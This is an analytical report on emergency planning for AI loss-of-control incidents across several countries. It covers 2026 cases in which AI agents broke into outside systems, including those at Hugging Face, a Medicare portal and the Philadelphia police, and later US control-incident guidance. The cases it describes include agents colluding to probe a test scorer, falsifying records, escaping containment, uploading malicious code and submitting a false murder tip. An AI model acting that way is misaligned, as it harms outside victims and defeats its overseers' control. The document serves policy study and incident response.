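China has come closer than Britain to putting AI among ordinary emergencies. Its Emergency Response Law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public security incidents, and divides the work into prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response, and recovery. The government's new National Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, lists "artificial intelligence security" as an area for mass monitoring and prevention, along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security.

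Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (previously titled *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*), conclude from this that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. They also cite President Xi Jinping's April 2025 call for systems of early risk warning and emergency response for AI. Their other evidence is a governance framework from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, updated that September, which made preventing loss of control one of its principles. But being on a list of things to monitor is modest evidence of what officials expect, and "artificial intelligence security" could cover anything from a leaked database to a rogue system.

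The detailed rules appear narrower. In September 2025 the same committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. These sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what companies should do in each of the four phases. The categories come from an existing standard and include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese rules so far mainly target harmful content and security problems. China's emergency procedure for AI is therefore largely for companies whose chatbots have been hacked or are producing forbidden material.

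The paper proposes that Chinese regulators require frontier safety policies, which several large AI companies have already adopted voluntarily. Under such a policy, a developer commits in advance to test its models for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It also sets a threshold for each ability and decides which safeguards to add if a model crosses it. Writing the policy belongs to the prevention phase, and repeating the tests at set intervals to the monitoring phase. The paper compares this approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

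The proposal would do little for the blacked-out town, although preventive rules are worth having and prevention costs less than rescue. The paper defines a catastrophe as something that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, far more than the blackout caused. The thresholds are also based on what a model is able to do, and the power company's agent didn't need any unusual ability. It found a password in an old file, which a model below every threshold for self-replication or weapons could also do.

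### Reporting to California's emergency office

California has put AI incidents in the hands of an emergency agency. Under Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, developers of the largest AI models must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines four kinds of incident:

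- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

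A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

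This last wording largely avoids the problem of intent. A prosecutor has to show that a person had a guilty mind, but a developer reporting under this law only has to imagine a person doing the same thing with one. If an agent empties a company's bank accounts, that would be theft if a human had done it, so nobody needs to settle whether the agent meant to steal.

The definitions still leave out most uninstructed actions. Nobody died in the blackout, the damage was well under $1 billion, and the agent got around its operator's controls, not its developer's, so the developer would have nothing to report. If a patient on home oxygen had died, the third category might apply, but the law doesn't define loss of control. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s strict definition, an agent that the company could shut off the next morning would not qualify.

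*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sorts such events by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. California's third category depends only on severity, so a developer might not have to report an agent that resisted removal from a hospital's network for three weeks without hurting anyone. That incident would be among the most useful for an emergency office to know about.

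Developers normally have 15 days to report. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours, and they may have to tell the police or another public safety agency. The power company is likely to notice the problem first, but it has no duty to report under this law. The Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public.

Californians don't yet know how well this works. There is no official count for 2026, because individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the office's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027. The law requires the office to collect and summarize reports and allows it to share them with other parts of government, but doesn't require it to write a response plan. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires developers to report safety incidents and sets a 72-hour deadline, according to Zhang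 and colleagues.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats loss of control as one of four systemic risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which should encourage companies to report before they are sure of the cause. Like much of the Stafford Act, the two-day deadline depends on consequences, so a blackout could qualify whether or not the AI agent that caused it was out of control, though one that engineers reverse in a day may not count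 as "irreversible".

### Australia's 10–20%

A group of Australian researchers has tried to score loss of control with the British government's method, which the government itself has not done. They asked 64 experts in AI and governance to assess five dangers, and summarized the results in *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. The experts put the chance of harm from loss of control in the next five years at 10–20%.

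The figure is the chance that Australia suffers at least "moderate" harm, a category that starts at ten deaths or just over $20 million in costs. It applies to a laboratory losing control of a model that copies itself, improves itself or breaks out of containment. The blackout fits better under another danger, "unauthorised AI behaviour", in which a user sets an agent one goal and the agent pursues others or exceeds its authority. The article gives no separate percentage for that danger.

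The Strategist article calls loss of control comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. The likelihoods are comparable, since 10–20% would score 4 on the British scale, the same as the pandemic scenario. The claim about consequences is harder to accept, because up to half the population falls ill in the British scenario, and the article doesn't estimate how many people a loss of control would harm.

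The score also depends on the period assessed. If the yearly chance is constant, 10–20% over five years is equivalent to 2.1–4.4% a year, or 4.1–8.5% over the two years that British assessors use for malicious risks. At the low end, the score falls from 4 to 3. The Australian researchers used five years for all five dangers, including the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, which British assessors would have judged over two. Using five years for loss of control in effect treats it as a hazard.

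The estimate is a collection of expert opinions, because there was no record of past events to use. The experts might also be more worried than average, since people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers. I would not put much weight on the difference between 10% and 20%, and I would not rule out 2%. But the exercise shows that assessors can apply the British method to this risk. Expert judgment already fills gaps in the data for other entries in the British register, so a lack of data can't be the whole reason for leaving this one out.

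The article also complains that Australia had nobody responsible for general-purpose AI, the kind behind most agents, although it has regulators for AI in medical devices and in aviation. Between 78% and 93% of the experts, depending on the danger, thought the government's measures were inadequate. The researchers wanted broader laws on critical infrastructure and a national AI safety institute, which the government announced that November. An institute can test models, but somebody else would have to lead the response if an agent escaped human control.

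### Absent, chronic or without a plan

A complaint that governments have ignored rogue AI could mean three different things, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

Autonomous AI misbehavior seems to be absent from the acute risks in Britain's public register, and Australia has no national risk assessment that could include it. Without an entry, the risk has no agreed worst case, no score and no lead department assigned through the register. The British government says it leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public version, and the classified assessment may well contain a scenario for this one. The omission still matters to the local planners and utilities who work from the public version. The government could easily add an entry, since it has just added seven or eight at once.

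It could mean that the government lists AI only as a chronic risk. This is a reasonable way to describe growing dependence on AI, and the government could still add an acute entry. But a chronic listing should not be counted as emergency preparation. Jarvis came close to counting it that way when he answered a question about loss of control by pointing to the chronic risk analysis, whose AI chapter doesn't cover loss of control.

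Or it could mean that officials have listed the risk but have no plan for responding to it. The science department's register is the most likely example, and California's reporting law is a milder one. China has a procedure, but it fits other kinds of AI incident better. This failure would do the most harm on the night of the blackout, and it is the hardest to prove because governments keep many of their plans secret. In an April 2026 letter about Britain's dependence on foreign technology, the MP Siân Berry complained that the government would not disclose its strategies for dealing with chronic risks (Berry, 2026). Britain has no published plan for a loss of control, but outsiders can't rule out an unpublished one.

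An exercise would settle the matter better than another parliamentary question. In 2027 ministers and hundreds of officials will rehearse hybrid attacks on Britain, in what Defence Online calls the country's largest home defense exercise in decades. The organizers could add an AI agent that belongs to a friendly company and keeps regaining access after engineers lock it out. They would then learn whether any of the participants had a phone number for the developer.

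## Who responded when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

On September 10, 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website. The company's security team emailed the report to an address that the affected agency keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Agency staff found the email the next afternoon.

The break-in was one of several that year in which AI agents got into other people's systems without being told to, while their developers were training or testing them. The companies involved contained every incident, and none became a disaster, but these incidents are the best evidence so far on whether it matters to responders that such an agent isn't quite a hazard or a threat.

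### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, has a website where researchers look up aggregate statistics. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the site and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent had just failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

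OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by August 12 but didn't send the email for another four weeks. Services Australia staff confirmed on September 15 that the weakness was real and rated the impact low. That afternoon they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, and at 6 p.m. they took the portal offline. Advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, heard two days later. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute on September 19, nine days after the email.

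That day someone in Gallagher's office texted Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, to ask whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He had not, because the first task was to get the matter "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective". The staffer suggested telling the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

Because officials labeled the case a cyber incident, they went to the cyber agencies first and left out the government's specialists in AI models. This probably made no difference, since the agent had done its work three months earlier and nobody had found any sign that it still had access. If the agent had still been moving through government networks, nine days would have been a long time to wait before asking what the model was likely to do next.

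The label also mattered to the police. In September ministers said a task force would consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether to refer the case to the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then the prime minister had described the break-in at a press conference. The HeadTopics article also says the agent broke no current law. Australian law does prohibit computer intrusions, and the government's legal reasoning isn't public because it has not released its full review.

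No emergency management agency appears in Information Age's account of the first nine days. This isn't much of a criticism, because there was no emergency to manage.

### Hugging Face

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched its records after a more serious one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face's production systems. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had run code on 41 units of the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They had also stored what they took in an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name.

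Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached any of its data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behavior in its test systems, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its responsibility on July 21.

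For four days, then, the victim investigated the intrusion while the developer didn't know its own agent was responsible. A developer may be the responders' most useful ally, but it can't help until someone traces the intruder to it. In this case the two companies made the connection by comparing notes, and they were lucky that each had kept evidence the other could recognize.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. On June 27 an alert led OpenAI staff to unexpected agent activity in the test environment, and they advised that the test could continue. On July 5 they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they had identified and resumed cyber testing on July 7. On July 8 agents reached the internet by a different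 route.

Fixing the defect and restarting is a normal way to handle a fault. OpenAI's restart is the clearest example from 2026 of practical harm from treating an adaptive source as a malfunction, even though few organizations understand AI agents better. The label may not fully explain the decision to restart. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp that the agents were communicating with each other, and a team that knew this might not have restarted the tests, whatever it called the problem. OpenAI later concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

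The initial response was almost entirely private. OpenAI's account names outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, the maker of the compromised software and the other affected companies, but no public body. That is only weak evidence that no public body knew, because Hugging Face, as a victim, could have gone to the police without OpenAI mentioning it. California's reporting law might have applied, because the agents tried to falsify records of their actions. Reports under that law are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the state received one.

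### What the agents wanted

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets and were not knowingly hacking the company. They had at first appeared to be trying to steal the answers. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

A month later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave a different explanation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's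 automatic scorer worked. They didn't need to steal the answers, because they had already worked out how to produce them.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, which the test's designers had not intended. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers and reject any that came from cheating. Hundreds of agents attacked a company to learn how to get around this check, which, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

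For the first month, the circulating explanation was that the agents were after the answers to a test they had been given to pass. Someone who knew only about that task would sensibly have guarded the answers. To choose better what to protect, an analyst would have needed to know about the agents' false belief, which investigators found afterward in written records of the agents' reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so it counts as misalignment rather than a simple mistake.

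The number of attackers is also a problem for planners who want to treat agent misbehavior as a hazard with a measurable frequency, because the flood formula assumes independent events. If each of the 1,200 agents had joined independently with a 1% chance, there would have been about 12 attackers, and 700 would have been practically impossible. So many joined because they could read each other's messages. A failure rate measured on agents working alone would therefore be of little use for predicting how a large group that can communicate will behave.

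This evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 records of individual agents. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely for much of the reading on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information, although they say it removed nothing important without saying so. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their scope, so their account of the agents' motives is more independent than anything published about why staff let the tests continue. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these investigations could take weeks or months.

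### Incidents that nobody had noticed

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began reviewing the records of its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A week later it disclosed that Claude had broken into three companies, two of which hadn't noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). The earliest break-in was in April.

Android Authority reported that Anthropic called its cases a containment failure and distinguished them from OpenAI's, in which the models had escaped from an isolated environment. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and the package ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company with no connection to the test, before the library's automatic defenses removed it. According to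 Notebookcheck, the model had noted that this would be an actual attack on the real internet, but had concluded that its surroundings were staged, partly because the calendar showed 2026.

A person who did the same while honestly believing it was a training exercise would bear little criminal guilt. Of the 2026 incidents, this one is the closest to an ordinary accident, and better-configured machines would probably have prevented it. But for the security company it was an attack, because an intruder stole its credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

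The public response came mainly from Congress. In a letter on the website of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, members complain that Anthropic was unwilling to give them the information they had asked for, and ask it to commit to a report as thorough as those on Hugging Face. Such a letter can embarrass a company but doesn't oblige it to answer.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a milder case, since it involved a public web form and no break-in. On July 18, a Claude model practicing tasks on randomly chosen websites filled in a form about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember someone who matched a description. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms. The website marked the tip as spam, and it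 never reached a detective.

Anthropic discovered on September 28 that its AI model had submitted a false homicide tip, told the police on October 7 and met them the next day. It also told the White House. The police found no sign that anyone had got into their systems, and called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Their statement is about the company's safeguards, as a city's letter to a contractor would be after a chemical leak, although a person who submitted the same tip could have been charged with making a false report.

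In both of these Anthropic cases, an automatic filter limited the damage. The software library's defenses were meant to stop human criminals and the police website's filter to stop human spammers, but both worked regardless of who or what had sent the material.

There is much less detail about Google and Meta. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. Including other documented cases, he counts over 80, and he thinks about half of those reached an outside party. He says Google's Gemini breached three companies in May but gives no details about Meta.

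These counts depend on how hard the companies search. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the Australian hearing on October 6 that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the company's email. A planner estimating a yearly frequency would have to rely on the developers for both the number of incidents and the number of runs in which one could have happened.

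### How long did it take?

The TechRadar piece gives delays of 84 days in Australia, 72 days for the police tip in Philadelphia and roughly four months for Google, but they are not comparable. The Australian figure runs from the breach to the email, the Philadelphia figure from the tip to Anthropic's discovery of it, and the Google figure from the breach to public confirmation. The author doesn't say when Google found out or when it told the three companies. The Google figure is also the weakest, because it rests on one vendor's article.

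The Australian figure is also a day too long. The breach happened on June 18 in the United States (June 19 in Australia), and the email arrived on September 10 in Australia (September 9 in the United States). The gap is 83 days in either country's dates.

The three incidents with full dates compare as follows, with the Medicare case in Australian time.

| Incident | Date | Developer found out | Developer told the affected party | Days to discovery | Days to notice |
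|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | by August 12 | September 10 | up to 54 | 83 |
| Philadelphia tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | 72 | 81 |

Hugging Face knew about its intruder before OpenAI did, so the nine days measure only how long it took to learn whose agents had broken in. Compared like for like, the other two delays are nearly the same, at 83 and 81 days.

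Evidence can be lost during a delay that long. The TechRadar author points out that many companies keep logs for only 90 days. On September 18, 91 days after the breach, Services Australia was still going through its logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. An agency with a 90-day limit would have lost the records from the night of the breach a day earlier.

### Why it took so long

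Most of the delay came before the developers knew anything had happened. This period lasted up to 54 of the 83 days in Australia, 72 of the 81 in Philadelphia and about three months in Anthropic's first case. Misconfigured tests partly explain it, because staff who believe a test is sealed off have little reason to look for damage outside it. Government labels did not cause this part of the delay.

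Secrecy may explain some of the rest. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach for 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister about a week before the email, although it isn't clear that Altman knew about the breach. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He said staff saw "a technical situation" and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That fits the choice of inbox, which was better suited to reporting a software bug than to admitting a break-in.

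McDonald also preferred to keep the breach quiet, and wrote on September 18 that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about it without mutual consent. Both sides had an ordinary reason for caution, since announcing a weakness before fixing it invites other intruders. But OpenAI went public about the Hugging Face attack within a day of making the connection, when Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and took far longer to disclose incidents that nobody else knew about.

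The companies could choose when to disclose the break-ins because nobody required them to. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion and said they would welcome a law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Here the division between hazards and threats probably did have an effect. In the United States, whoever is in charge of a plant that spills more than a set quantity of a hazardous chemical must immediately call a federal hotline. Cyber reporting rules mostly put the duty on the victim instead, since attackers aren't expected to report themselves, but a victim that hasn't noticed a break-in can't report it. An AI developer whose agent breaks into a hospital is in the position of the chemical company, but the event falls under the cyber rules.

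On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting within a set time and a new AI safety regulator. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Under that offense, a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that no company should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

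The small scale of the harm is a good explanation for the government's pace. Services Australia took five days, including a weekend, to check a report of a weakness in an old statistics site, with no personal data involved. The Mandarin's *O’Neil invokes new cyber powers as Medibank hack explodes* reported that when criminals hacked the health insurer Medibank in 2022, ministers invoked the National Coordination Mechanism, which brings agencies together in a crisis, and sent police and Signals Directorate staff into the company. That hack did far more harm and also had a human culprit, so the comparison can't show which difference brought in the police. If anything, AI's involvement got the Medicare breach more attention than its impact deserved, since the prime minister held a press conference about it, which is unusual for a breach of a statistics portal.

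The misfit had some practical effects in 2026, including the AI Safety Institute's late call, the police investigation that nobody requested and, most seriously, OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July. These effects were smaller than those of poor monitoring and of having no duty to report. No public agency had to stop an agent that was still running, because each incident was over before officials are known to have heard about it.

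The closest thing to a live test came about a week before the hearing, when OpenAI detected another agent's hack of a New South Wales government system and alerted the state within 48 hours. This suggests that detection had been the main obstacle, because OpenAI had begun monitoring its training runs in real time while Australian law had not changed. But by then the company was also under heavy public pressure. Forty-eight hours is still slow for an emergency. At Hugging Face, the agents went from their first foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

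## Does the American category of control incident fill the gap?

On October 16, 2026, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and test AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and helps protect government networks; and CISA. They call incidents like the ones at Hugging Face and Services Australia "SI control incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order told federal agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

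### What counts as a control incident

A control incident is an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". The limits can be explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. A control near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Both definitions appear in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

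Neither definition requires anyone to have a motive, or anything to break. The power company's agent would have caused a control incident when it logged in with the engineer's password, well before the blackout. If the login had failed because the password had expired, the attempt would probably have been a near-miss. California's law would not have required a report even after the blackout. The word "implicit" is also useful because it fits the false tip to the Philadelphia police, since nobody would suppose that practicing on websites included inventing a witness to a murder. Whether the tip was "significant" is a matter of judgment, so a company that preferred not to count it could leave it out.

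The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. A single break-in can be both. The one in July was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI.

The federal statute on government information security also counts a violation of security policy as an incident, whoever commits it, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. An agent that uses someone else's password would often already qualify. The main effect of the new term is to make the agent, as well as the system it entered, a subject of investigation. The term also covers events that would be hard to describe as cyber incidents. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery in unauthorized ways, contacting outsiders without permission and making unauthorized financial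 transactions.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. Giving an agent a goal doesn't count as directing it to use every means of reaching that goal. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes an example from tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026. The testers set advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge. Although the testers hadn't directed it to, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

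The agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from planted instructions (prompt injection) or from a backdoor, a secret alteration that makes a model misbehave on a signal. In both cases a person wanted the result, so the ordinary methods for threats apply. Investigators need to find that person and close the route they used, and may not need to retrain the model. An agent that broke its limits unprompted, however, may do so again after every route is closed. Excluding instructed actions therefore makes sense as a way of sorting causes, but it assumes that somebody knows the cause.

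The ten practices cover an incident in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover, and report. Organizations should assess the risk before they start a training run or a test, and watch the agents with monitors that the agents can't interfere with. When something goes wrong, they should save the evidence, shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones, and restart only after checking that the agents are contained. They should tell the people whose systems were affected, make any reports the law requires, and voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA.

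### From malfunction to control incident

The category came out of work that began in July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan gave NIST the task of incorporating AI into the country's existing incident response methods. NIST held a workshop on this on May 14, 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. In the opening talk, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) of NIST proposed dividing AI incidents into two classes.

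They called one class "AI under attack", which covers attacks on AI, such as stealing a model, corrupting its training data or planting instructions for it. They called the other "misuse or malfunction", which covers harm from AI, caused by the way people use a system or the way it fails. Malfunctions included hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, and reward hacking, which is gaming the measure of success. A model that rewrites the tests it was supposed to pass would therefore have counted as a faulty product.

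An emergency planner would find the misuse-or-malfunction class awkward because it contains both hazards and threats. It includes both a criminal who gets a chatbot's help with a biological weapon and a chatbot that makes things up. Raunak and Cihon classify incidents by the role the AI played, while planners classify them by whether anyone meant harm.

Other speakers used different categories, but none had a separate one for agents that act on their own. Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, used three groups in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026): attacks on AI, intentional misuse, and unintentional harms, which he labeled "accidents, failures, malfunctions, hazards". Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, presented work from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that serves American intelligence agencies. Its researchers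 had found that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved. They listed "unauthorized decisions" among the unintentional kinds. This was reasonable in 2021, when few AI systems could do much after somebody blocked them.

*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a talk by NIST computer scientist Nelson (2026), shows the gap most clearly. Special Publication 800-61 is NIST's standard guide for cybersecurity response teams, first issued in 2004 and last revised in 2025. Nelson listed the roles AI could play in an incident: it could be the victim, deceive people for an attacker or a defender, or make either more effective. None of these roles fits the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they weren't working for an attacker or a defender.

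After the summer's incidents, the October guidance took this behavior out of the malfunction class, at least for agents in training and testing. NIST's report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, came out in early November and mostly kept the division from May. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a two-part revision of 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The report also describes a separate document on highly capable agents that exceed their task during training and evaluation, which matches the October guidance. An agent working at a power company would presumably fall under Part B, if NIST writes it. The report sets no deadlines.

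### What the category solves

The agencies have described a kind of event that is neither an accident nor an attack, and their advice draws on both traditions. They tell organizations to design controls assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which is how a security team thinks about an intruder. They also advise pausing similar agents when one misbehaves, which is closer to grounding a type of aircraft after a crash.

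If an incident happens while a model is in training, the developer should recover in a way that doesn't reinforce the behavior or make later misbehavior harder to detect. This practice has no obvious precedent in planning for either hazards or threats. A river doesn't learn from levee repairs, and although a burglar may learn from being arrested, the police are not training him.

The advice on restarting addresses OpenAI's mistake in July, when it resumed its tests too soon. The agencies recommend replaying an incident to check that the stronger controls would have caught it. That check alone might not have been enough, because the agents then got out by a different route. The recommendation to investigate similar agents would probably have been more useful, since it might have led OpenAI's staff to discover that the agents were communicating.

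The category doesn't yet help with estimating likelihood. Reports of near-misses could eventually supply some of the missing data, as long as organizations also report how many runs they made and under what conditions. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, a rate of about 0.002%. In the British tests, agents took unauthorized action in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, a rate almost 4,000 times as high.

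Both figures are correct. The British testers allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see the most that the agents could do, and they counted a wider range of actions. A planner who had only the incident counts, ten and three, would learn almost nothing. McGregor made a similar point about self-driving cars, which can become safer per mile while their accidents rise because more of them are on the road. Eurasia Review suggests that every near-miss report should give the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what happened as a result. That would be a good start, but planners would also need the number of runs.

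### Who it applies to

The guidance is voluntary and has no legal force, so it doesn't let the President declare a disaster, give the FBI grounds for a warrant or settle who leads the response. The agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA singled out "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers, the organizations that put agents to work. The power company is a deployer, so although the definition fits its agent very well, the advice is meant mainly for other kinds of organizations.

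Voluntary guidance can still affect what companies do. Writing in the National Law Review, a lawyer who contributes to NIST's AI consortium expects the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed or used an AI system reasonably. She also expects the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. This is plausible, since courts often look at published standards when deciding what a careful company would have done. Insurers could use the term to explicitly cover control incidents or to exclude them.

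FEMA seems to have had no part in the guidance. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, wrote it with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. A group within NIST's consortium commented on the draft. The guidance draws on NIST's cybersecurity frameworks and the NIST center's experience testing advanced models. NIST invited AI developers, incident responders, infrastructure companies, academics, cybersecurity professionals and people from government to the May workshop. The published speaker list includes a crisis response specialist from Google and a panelist from Hugging Face, but nobody from FEMA or a state emergency office. FEMA staff may have been among the 400 people in the audience.

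Their absence is understandable, because the guidance is meant to stop agents from escaping from tests, and FEMA has no expertise in that. CISA is in the same department as FEMA and could pass on what it learns. But voluntary reports under the guidance go to a standards body and an intelligence agency, so an emergency manager would hear about a pattern of near-misses at power companies only if someone at one of those two bodies thought to tell her.

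The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a workshop presentation from an industry body founded by AI developers, warned against assuming that reporting rules can substitute for the capacity to respond. The warning is sound, and it also applies to the October guidance. The Forum, whose members have an interest in long deadlines, also advised against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

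### The victims

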